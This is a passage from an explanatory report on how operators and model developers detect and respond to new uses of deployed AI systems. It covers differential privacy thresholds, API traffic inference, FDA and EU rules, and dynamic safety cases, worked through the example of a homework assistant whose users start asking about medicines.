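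Under differential privacy, even the name of a new category can be a disclosure. If only one user mentions a rare disease, publishing its name reveals that somebody did. The standard solution, which Desfontaines (2020) traces to work on releasing search queries, is to count the people in each category, add noise and publish only the categories above a threshold. Urania's version sets the threshold at

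τ = (1/ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1) × δ′)], rounded up

where ε′ = ε/*k*, δ′ = δ/*k* and *k* is the number of categories that one protected record can affect. The noise never exceeds τ, so a category with one member appears only if the noise takes its highest possible value, which happens with probability at most δ′.

The table shows the chance of publishing a new category with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, if each person counts at most once in that category.

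| Categories affected (*k*) | Threshold | 20 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 89 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1,773 | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Urania's guarantee protects single conversations, each of which can contribute five keywords. A parent with 20 conversations can affect up to 100 keywords, and protecting the parent rather than each conversation would require the threshold of 1,773. Without that change, the limit on privacy loss across all 20 conversations is 20 times the stated ε. Liu and colleagues leave protection per person as an open problem. Clio's minimum number of accounts comes closer to protecting people, although an attacker can open several accounts.

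Gaussian noise would reduce the threshold of 1,773 to roughly 400, which would still almost always hide a group of 200 people. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, improve on Gaussian noise when the operator needs only the categories, not their sizes. They also prove that under some privacy settings no single method is best once a person can affect more than one category.

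"Insulin" might not appear in Urania's summaries even if it passed the threshold. When Urania draws its keywords from private conversations, a language model cuts an initial list to about 200, favouring common words. The insulin questions would also need their own cluster. If Urania sorted the homework company's two million monthly conversations into 3,700 clusters, the average cluster would hold about 540 conversations. A group of 2,000 parents with one conversation each might then be visible, but a group of 200 probably wouldn't be. With 300 clusters, the average would be about 6,700, and even the group of 2,000 might not be visible.

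### Counting a use that is already on the list

Once the company has defined a category for insulin questions, it can count them privately with almost no loss of accuracy. The category's name is no longer a secret, so the count doesn't need a threshold. If each person affects only this count, the noise added for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A rise from 200 people to 400 would be obvious, since chance variation around 200 is about 14.

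If each person could affect 100 counts, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141. That could obscure a rise from 200 to 400, but a rise from 20,000 to 24,000 would still be clear. At scale, differential privacy hardly affects the monitoring of known uses, but it can prevent an operator from discovering small unknown ones.

Repeated reports weaken the privacy guarantee. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 12 for a parent who appears in all of them. The company could keep the total at ε = 1 by splitting it across the twelve reports, but each report would then need about 12 times as much noise. Liu and colleagues have not yet adapted Urania to a continuous stream of new conversations.

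The guarantee covers only what the system publishes. It doesn't stop staff from reading the original conversations or a company from running a more revealing analysis internally.

### Conversations the monitor never receives

Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Tamkin and colleagues exclude certain of these accounts from Clio, even in safety investigations. If a dangerous use grew only among the excluded accounts, neither clustering nor a better statistical test would find it.

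Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues described it in 2024, also doesn't support analysis by geography. This protects users, but it would hide differences between places, which in the WildChat study were far larger than differences over time.

Consent also limits the sample, as it did when OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations. In a trial where outside researchers designed studies with Clio, Anthropic sampled coding conversations only from consumers who had let it use their data to improve its models. If half the homework assistant's users agreed to such analysis but only a tenth of the parents asking about insulin did, a group of 200 of those parents would contribute only 20 people to the sample, and a minimum group size of 50 would hide them.

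Data-protection law affects both the published results and the analysis behind them. Anthropic checks its releases against draft European guidelines on anonymity, under which nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information or infer something specific about that person. Even if the results pass, EU and UK law require a lawful basis for analysing personal conversations and set stricter conditions for health data.

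### How closely an operator should look

The argument for looking more closely is that a few people can cause or suffer serious harm. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide important clusters. The safety version of Clio therefore lets authorised staff trace clusters to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* distinguishes this version from the research version. Without the link to accounts, investigators could have found the spam cluster but not removed the accounts behind it.

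But a tool that traces spam to its senders could also identify people planning a protest. Tamkin and colleagues list threats to civil liberties and a loss of users' trust among Clio's risks, and they discussed government access to the data with civil society experts. Mehta warns that people who fear exposure may stop asking about mental health crises, domestic violence or misconduct at work. That would harm them and make the monitoring results misleading. If pupils stopped mentioning self-harm because they thought the company was reading their messages, the company might conclude that fewer pupils were in distress.

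For known uses, operators can largely avoid this conflict by publishing noisy counts. But finding small new groups requires a person or model to examine the conversations in detail, and strict access rules protect users only as long as the company follows them. Deleting the conversations is safer because nobody can misuse them later. The homework company could keep its monthly counts and delete the conversations after searching them for new uses. But if it missed the insulin questions in January, it could not go back in June to find out when they began.

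## Model APIs: inferring what other companies have built

The homework company knows that its product is a homework assistant, but the developer of the language model behind it may not. Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API). The company's software sends a request containing a pupil's question and some instructions, and the model sends back an answer. The developer doesn't see the product, the pupil or what anyone does with the answer. If a customer launches a medical product, the developer's only clue may be a change in the requests.

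Anthropic's Clio study left out business customers. The company first analysed its API traffic in September 2025, in the Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude.

### What Anthropic learned from its API traffic

Anthropic randomly sampled one million API records from August 2025, from customers who accounted for about half of its direct API traffic. Each record was one request with its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Anthropic used Claude to match the records to O*NET, a US catalogue of work tasks, and also clustered them. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API use, compared with 36% of chat use. Education made up 3.6% of API use, compared with 12.3% of chat use.

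Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, compared a million API records with a million chats from one week in November 2025:

| | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 74% | 46% |
| Delegated with little back-and-forth | 64% | 32% |
| Task judged successful | 49% | 67% |

A person in a chat may notice a mistake and ask again, whereas a program may pass the mistake straight to a customer or another system. A safety assessment that relies on the user to catch errors therefore provides little evidence about automated use.

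The gap in success rates is harder to interpret. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users succeed more often because they can clarify and correct. But API requests arrive with "no metadata linking them to prior exchanges", so Claude had to judge each request and answer in isolation. It may have marked a task as failed when the customer's software completed it in a later step.

The classifiers' error rates on real API traffic are also unknown. For chats, the researchers compared the classifiers' labels with human ratings of a few transcripts that users had submitted as feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data.

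The August sample is missing half of the traffic, which leaves even more room for error. If a use made up 2% of the sampled half, its share of all direct API traffic could be anywhere from 1% to 51%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to search a database or send an email. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 to 10. One of the riskier clusters of calls, with an average rating of 4.4, retrieved patients' medical records. Of all the calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

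But Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. It didn't know whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believed many apparent data thefts were tests. It could also mistake a supervised agent for an unsupervised one if a person reviewed the work afterwards.

### OpenRouter's wider but shallower view

OpenRouter gives customers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, so it can compare traffic that no single developer sees. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The records included times, lengths and the models used, but no text.

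OpenRouter used a Google classifier to sort about 0.25% of prompts by topic, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. That still yields 2.5 million labels per billion requests, so sample size isn't the main problem.

The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens of English. The average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens, so the classifier would cover about 4% of a prompt that long. If a prompt opened with a company's instructions, the user's question might be cut off. Aubakirova and colleagues also left the "other" category out of most analyses, although a new use might well be classified there.

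OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately software developers. The study doesn't cover companies' internal systems or models that people run on their own computers, and a hospital is probably less willing than a hobbyist to share data for a discount. The rise in programming from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year therefore describes OpenRouter's customers better than it describes AI use in general.

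### Clues in a request

The most direct clue is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a customer sends with each request. "You are a friendly tutor for pupils aged 11 to 16" describes both the purpose and the users, like a short operational design domain. But it describes only the use the company intended, and it stays the same when parents start asking the tutor about medicines. Other customers write only "You are a helpful assistant", which describes neither the purpose nor the users.

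Tool definitions, which list the software a model may use, are harder to fake because the product won't work without them. A tool that edits patients' charts suggests a hospital, and one that saves flashcards suggests a school. But the definitions don't show whether the charts belong to real patients.

Thousands of requests with identical wording around a changing passage suggest an automated process, and the wording may reveal its purpose. Such templates can also cause false alarms. If a company rewrites its template, all its requests change at once, and a two-sample test may detect a large shift even though users are doing the same things as before.

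Language is a weaker clue, since requests in Swahili might come from a clinic in Kenya or a translation agency in London. The customer's billing address doesn't reliably show where the users are either, because a company can pay its bills in one country and serve users in another. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their regional figures, which use billing addresses.

The volume and timing of API traffic can distinguish office software from consumer products. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that it had begun sampling conversations continuously rather than one week at a time. In chats and Cowork, its product for longer tasks, the share of personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The share in API traffic also rose at weekends, from a lower starting point. An operator that compared a Tuesday with a Sunday could therefore mistake the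 usual weekend change for a new population of users. Timing can also mislead because office software may run overnight, for example when an insurer processes a day's claims at 3 a.m.

Finally, a customer may declare its intended use when it signs up. The developer can compare this with the other clues, but a customer that adds a product later may never update its declaration.

### One request, three possible customers

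The request "Summarise this patient's notes in 100 words" could come from a medical student practising on invented cases, an insurer reviewing a claim, or ward staff preparing for a change of shift. If the summary omits a penicillin allergy, the student may lose a mark, the insurer may misjudge the claim, and the ward staff may give the patient a dangerous drug.

A topic classifier would label all three "health". Finer labels may not help much either. In the OpenRouter study, health was the most fragmented of the leading categories, with no subcategory above 25%.

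The developer can combine clues using Bayes' rule. In this invented example, the request arrives at 3 a.m. and includes a tool for editing patients' charts. That tool appears in 60% of requests from wards and 2% of other requests, whatever the time of day.

| | Student | Insurer | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any clues | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of requests sent at night | 10% | 2% | 25% |
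| Probability after seeing the time | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Probability after also seeing the tool | 3% | 0.4% | 96% |

The time almost rules out the insurer, and the tool almost rules out the student. But the 96% depends on the assumptions behind it. To estimate the percentages, the developer would need many customers whose purpose it already knew. The table also omits a fourth possibility, a software company testing a hospital product on fictional patients, which could send exactly the same request.

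### When one customer looks like a new population

Tool use on OpenRouter jumped in May 2025. The web version of OpenRouter's *State of AI* study attributes most of the jump to "one sizable account". Anyone who saw only the total might have concluded that customers in general had started building agents.

A real influx of people can look much the same. In late November 2025, requests to xAI's models through OpenRouter shifted from mostly programming to a wider range of uses. Aubakirova and colleagues link this to consumer apps offering an xAI model for free, which probably brought in many people who weren't programmers.

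A developer's own product can distort its figures too. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that Claude Code, its coding agent, had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. Anthropic could explain this effect because it built the product, but it would have to guess how a customer's agent divides its work.

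The changes a developer notices can depend on whether it counts customers, requests or people. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, who together send 100 million requests a month on behalf of 10 million people. The table shows the medical share before and after each of two separate changes. In one, a hospital group joins and sends four million requests for 2,000 doctors. In the other, 100,000 parents start using existing homework apps to ask about medicines, and each sends two requests.

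| Medical share of | Before | Hospital group joins | Parents arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with medical products | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Requests | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| End users | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Counting requests shows the developer the hospital's use but little of the parents', and counting end users does the opposite. The developer can count end users only if its customers send an identifier for each one, and even then the count would leave out the hospital's patients, who could be harmed without ever using the product.

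Counting tokens also gives a different result from counting requests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming prompts are 3.5 times as long and make up half of all tokens, they make up only about 22% of requests.

A few large customers also make a huge sample less informative than it looks. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the customers' shares of requests, the effective number of customers is

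*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

If 1,000 customers each send the same number of requests, *N* is 1,000. If one sends 20% of the requests and the others share the rest equally, *N* is about 25. Even a million requests would then provide only about as much information about differences between customers as a sample of 25 customers with equal usage. The developer should therefore recalculate any trend with each of its largest customers removed in turn before announcing it.

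### How little developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed less about use after release than about most other subjects. Part of the fall may be because the index added questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the entire industry as opaque about how people use its models, and finds that many such gaps have persisted for three years.

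In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses score better overall, and their lead is especially large in the "upstream" part, which covers how developers build their models. Their higher overall scores are therefore weak evidence that they disclose more about their customers' products.

A company with a low score publishes little but may still know a lot. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use. But its own API reports show that a company can hold millions of requests without knowing what its customers have built.

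### Resellers and open-weight models

Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to Claude, but Anthropic's API figures cover only traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic. A hospital that moved from Anthropic's API to a reseller would disappear from those figures, even if it used the model in the same way for the same patients. The reseller may know more about the hospital, but it may have no reason to look for medical uses or report them to Anthropic.

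Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may leave no central record, because a company can run one on its own computers without sending the developer any requests. Some of this use goes through OpenRouter, where open-weight models accounted for about a third of tokens by late 2025. Small models lost share there, but Aubakirova and colleagues warn that total use of small models may still have risen, because these are the models people most often run themselves.

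Traffic from hosting services is therefore a biased sample of how open-weight models are used. Roleplay made up about 52% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, but a hospital might choose an open-weight model to keep patients' notes inside its own network. The developer would see the roleplay but not the hospital's use. Better statistics can't make up for the missing data, so the hospital has to monitor its own inputs.

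### Asking customers or inferring from traffic

A developer can also ask its customers what they have built. A hospital, for example, can say whether a nurse checks each summary, which the developer could not learn from traffic analysis.

Anthropic's June report shows how much a survey can add to usage data, although it covered Claude users and not API customers. Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their use. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers also use Claude for other work. Anyone who inferred people's jobs from their requests would have missed most of the managers. The survey is also biased, because it excluded infrequent users and people chose whether to respond.

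Customers can also be wrong about their own products. If the developer had asked the homework company who used its assistant, the company would have honestly answered "pupils". Others may lie, especially if admitting to a medical use means extra checks or a higher price. Inferring the use from traffic can catch both problems, but it requires software to analyse customers' confidential instructions and their users' messages. It may not be possible for customers with zero data retention agreements.

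The better approach is for the developer to ask the company what it has built, then use the traffic to decide when to ask again. The developer could record the answer, such as "homework help for pupils aged 11 to 16", and write to the company if medical questions passed 2% of its requests. The company might reply that its biology course now covers painkillers. The developer couldn't easily check whether the course explained the questions, but the company could, by looking at which lessons the pupils had opened before asking them.

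## What rules and safety-case methods require after a change is detected

When the model developer writes to the homework company about a rise in medical questions, the letter protects people only if someone acts on it. Rao and colleagues found little agreement on what to do once a change is detected. Their report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and one was unsure "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

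The report collects anonymous remarks, so it can't show how many companies lack a plan. Participants suggested that companies lack one because thorough monitoring is expensive, some customers won't pay for it, and many organisations don't have staff who could interpret an alarm. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, leaves open how often to monitor and whether the effort should depend on the risk.

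Existing rules mostly require action when a company changes its system or when the system causes harm. Few require it simply because people have started using the system for something new.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. For some changes, the maker can instead list them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application.

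FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the new version describes the same three parts.

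One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. If it fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the new version.

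The 2024 guidance lists drift as one possible trigger for retraining. It also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the previous version, which guards against slow deterioration. Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 90%, the permitted loss is 2 percentage points, and each update lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points. If the maker compares each update only with the previous version, every update passes, and sensitivity falls to 82.5% after five updates. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because sensitivity would be 3 points lower.

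A plan can't extend a device's intended use. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that helps primary-care doctors assess skin lesions wants to offer a version directly to patients. This would require a new application because use by patients carries risks that the plan did not consider. A maker also needs a new application to use data from patients outside the intended population. Even a listed change needs one if the maker departs from the protocol in a way that could significantly affect safety, for example by judging a ventilator model against a different standard of correctness from the one it promised.

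These rules govern the maker's changes to the device much more strictly than changes in the conditions where it is used. If a hospital's patients change and the maker leaves the software alone, the plan calls for action only if the maker wrote in a trigger for it. The guidance suggests questions for makers to answer, such as how they will respond to previously unknown risks and whether they can restore an earlier version. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from a plan the FDA has authorised will generally be breaking the law.

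The FDA is still gathering ideas about the rest. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it asked companies and hospitals what prompts them to examine a device more closely and how they define and respond to worse performance, and stated that the request set no policy. The agency's guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA aims to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year.

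In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and some of its 26 questions concern monitoring after release. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be reasonable only if monitoring could detect harm quickly and someone were required to act on it. Hospitals often wait weeks for the outcomes that would reveal harm, so this approach looks risky for devices whose mistakes are hard to see.

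Hospitals also have to decide who can intervene, and Marcus Schabacker wants them to do so before they introduce a tool. He heads ECRI, a healthcare-safety non-profit with an FDA contract to help develop ways of evaluating AI devices in use (ECRI, 2026). Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into service. A nurse may need to override the device within seconds, while bringing it back requires evidence that the problem is gone.

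### The EU's rules and developers' own frameworks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes monitoring a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or marks students' exams. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer meets the Act's requirements must correct it immediately or, where appropriate, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner if someone has died.

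Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. A substantial modification is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider specified them in advance, as with the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

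The parents' questions would probably not count either, even if the homework assistant were a high-risk system. They change the inputs, but the company has changed neither the assistant nor its stated purpose. The company would change that purpose if it began advertising the assistant as a source of medical advice.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Providers can check the current text for the date that applies to them. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

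The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can choose to sign, comes closest to treating a new use as a trigger for reassessment. Under its safety chapter, signatories must update their risk assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their earlier justification no longer holds. Examples include a material change in how people use the model, in the systems that incorporate it, or in its capabilities, as well as a serious incident. If the developer itself is making the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

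The code sets no numerical threshold for "material", and the safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Wrong doses from a homework assistant would probably not qualify as such a risk. A developer that sells its model through an API may also not notice that customers have built something new with it.

Developers' own safety frameworks focus on capability. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full new assessment once a model had become notably more capable, as measured by a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in deployment conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model or releasing its weights,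 but OpenAI itself decides whether to make those changes. Neither version lists a shift in what ordinary users ask as a trigger, although OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance after recognising that use.

### Safety cases that respond to measurements

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a way to connect monitoring to the written safety argument. Engineers identify the parts of the argument they are least sure about, including its assumptions, and choose something to measure for each. They then monitor those measurements, analyse whether the argument still deserves the same confidence, and respond. Rules agreed in advance link measurements to responses. For example, a breach might create a task for an engineer to review every claim that depends on the failed assumption.

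The homework company assumed that its users were pupils asking about school subjects. It could link that assumption to the share of medical conversations, with a limit of 2%. If the share reached 3%, the effect on the argument would be as follows:

| Part of the argument | Depends on the assumption? | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers found serious errors in 1% of the test answers | No | Still valid |
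| That rate is acceptable because a mistake costs a pupil only a mark or two | Yes | Needs review |
| The assistant is acceptably safe | Yes, through the claim above | Needs review |

The earlier diagram attached the assumption to the top claim, so a breach would require a review of the whole argument. Attaching it to the second claim would limit the review to the claims that depend on the assumption.

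Under UL 4600, a breached safety performance indicator means that the related claim is false. Marking a claim for review is a weaker step. A medical share of 3% shows that the company was wrong about its users, but the assistant may still be answering them well.

Ratiu and colleagues explain that a breach low in the safety argument need not be an emergency, because claims about single components fail fairly often and other safeguards and safety margins usually stop the fault from causing a loss. A chatbot may have fewer of these protections, since a wrong dose can go straight from the model to a parent. UL 4600 also requires companies to link each measurement to the version of the system that produced it. If the homework company had updated its model in the week the questions increased, it would need that record to separate the effect of new users from that of the new model.

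In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues adapt the idea to the most capable AI models. They propose a partly automated system for revising a safety case as the model and its surroundings change, using safety performance indicators to detect when a claim may have failed. Their demonstration on a sample safety case about a model's hacking abilities illustrates the design but doesn't establish that it would work inside a company. Like any such system, it can monitor only the assumptions that people have written down.

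### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the homework assistant handles two million conversations a month, and the medical share has risen from 1% to 3%, or about 2,000 conversations a day. The company has agreed that no more than 1 in 1,000 medical replies may be dangerous. It also has a response plan, with each step's owner and time limit:

| Step | Owner | Time limit | If the step is late or fails |
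|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Analyst on call | 24 hours after the alarm | Treat the change as real |
| Test 300 medical replies | Head of safety | 48 hours after the alarm | Restrict medical answers |
| Restrict | Engineer on call | 1 hour after the order | Switch the assistant off |
| Test 3,000 replies | Head of safety | 10 days after the alarm | Keep the restriction |
| Revise the safety case | Its editor, with an independent reviewer | 30 days after the alarm | Keep the restriction |
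| Withdraw the assistant | Chief executive | 4 hours after evidence that the restriction is inadequate | Head of safety withdraws it |

The analyst first checks for a harmless explanation, such as a new biology course, a fault in the classifier or one school sending thousands of similar questions. The analyst reads a sample of the flagged conversations, under the company's privacy rules, and finds that most come from parents asking about medicines. If the sample had included a clearly dangerous reply, the plan would have let the analyst order the restriction at once.

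Two pharmacists then split 300 replies between them, which takes about five hours at two minutes per reply. If 1% of replies were dangerous, the pharmacists would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the true rate were 0.2%, twice the agreed limit, the chance would be only 45%, so finding none would not be enough to close the case. As with Waymo's closed lanes, ruling out a rate above the limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean results in a row, or just over six working days of checking.

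They find four dangerous replies among the 300, all to questions about taking two medicines together. The estimated rate is 1.3%, though the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 3.4%. Even 0.4% is well above the limit, so the head of safety can order the restriction without waiting for the larger test. The assistant now tells parents to consult a pharmacist or call a medical helpline.

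The restriction depends on a classifier that recognises 95% of medical conversations, so about 100 a day still get through. At the estimated rate, one or two of these receive a dangerous reply. One weakness of such plans that Ratiu and colleagues list is that restricting a system may not be enough to prevent losses. The company could also check the assistant's replies for doses. If dangerous replies continued at a rate the head of safety considered unacceptable, the chief executive would have to withdraw the assistant.

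In this case the second check works, and the company has to revise its argument. It can keep medicines outside the assistant's scope, which requires evidence that the assistant reliably refers parents elsewhere, or include them, which requires a better model and a new test of its answers. It chooses the first option because it has no staff to keep medical advice up to date. In the revised safety case, the company no longer assumes that only pupils use the assistant. It argues that the assistant refers medical questions to somebody qualified, and cites a new test of those referrals. The independent reviewer has to approve the revised case, since the people who built the restriction may be too ready to believe that it works.

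### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting too soon

The 48-hour limit comes from an estimate of the harm that could occur in the meantime. If 1% of 2,000 daily replies are dangerous, there will be 40 dangerous replies in two days and 200 in ten. With ten times as many medical conversations, there would be 40 in less than five hours. A fixed deadline for every alarm would be too slow for some and unnecessarily short for others. Ratiu and colleagues also make the response deadline depend on fleet size and the increase in risk.

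If 40 dangerous replies are too many, the company has to restrict the assistant before it has any test results. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a dangerous reply is compared with a refused question. Restriction is the better choice if

*p* × *h* × *m* × *D* > *b* × *R*

where *p* is the chance that the new use is harmful, *h* the share of dangerous replies if it is, *m* the number of medical conversations the restriction stops each day, and *b* the number of all conversations it stops. *D* is the cost of a dangerous reply and *R* the cost of a refusal.

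Before the test, the company might put *p* at 20% and *h* at 1%. The restriction stops about 1,900 medical conversations a day. If its classifier also blocks 2% of schoolwork by mistake, it stops another 1,300. The restriction then prevents an average of 3.8 dangerous replies a day and causes 3,200 refusals, so it is worthwhile if one dangerous reply is more than about 840 times as bad as a refusal. Many people would say that recommending a dangerous dose for a child is that bad. Nobody would say so about a wrong date in a history essay, so a rise in history questions doesn't justify restricting the assistant before the tests are finished.

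A better classifier makes early action easier to justify. If the classifier blocked only 0.2% of schoolwork, the ratio would fall to about 530. After the pharmacists' test, the case for acting is much stronger even with the original classifier, because the company now expects to prevent about 25 dangerous replies a day, and the ratio falls to about 130.

However, refusals also have drawbacks, because most of the 1,900 parents would have received a safe answer, and some will be asking at night with nobody else to consult. If they turn to a worse source, the restriction may cause harm that the company never sees. Giving parents the number of a helpline that is open would disadvantage them much less than a bare refusal.

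Frequent false alarms would make automatic restriction too disruptive. The daily test described earlier has a 5% false-alarm rate, which gives about 18 false alarms a year. If each led to a ten-day restriction, the company could be blocking medical questions for half the year without any real change in inputs. An analyst who can dismiss each alarm within a day would spend at most 18 days a year on them, and the company would not have to restrict anything. This is the argument for investigating first, unless the possible harm is so severe that even a day's delay is too long.

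The company also needs a rule for lifting the restriction, and it can't rely on the medical share alone. Once parents learn that the assistant won't discuss medicines, many will stop asking. The share could then fall below 2% and the alarm would stop, even though the model would still give the same dangerous answers if the company lifted the restriction. A participant in the NIST workshops raised a similar problem, asking how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. The company should keep the restriction until the model passes a test on medical questions, and count the questions the assistant refuses along with those it answers.
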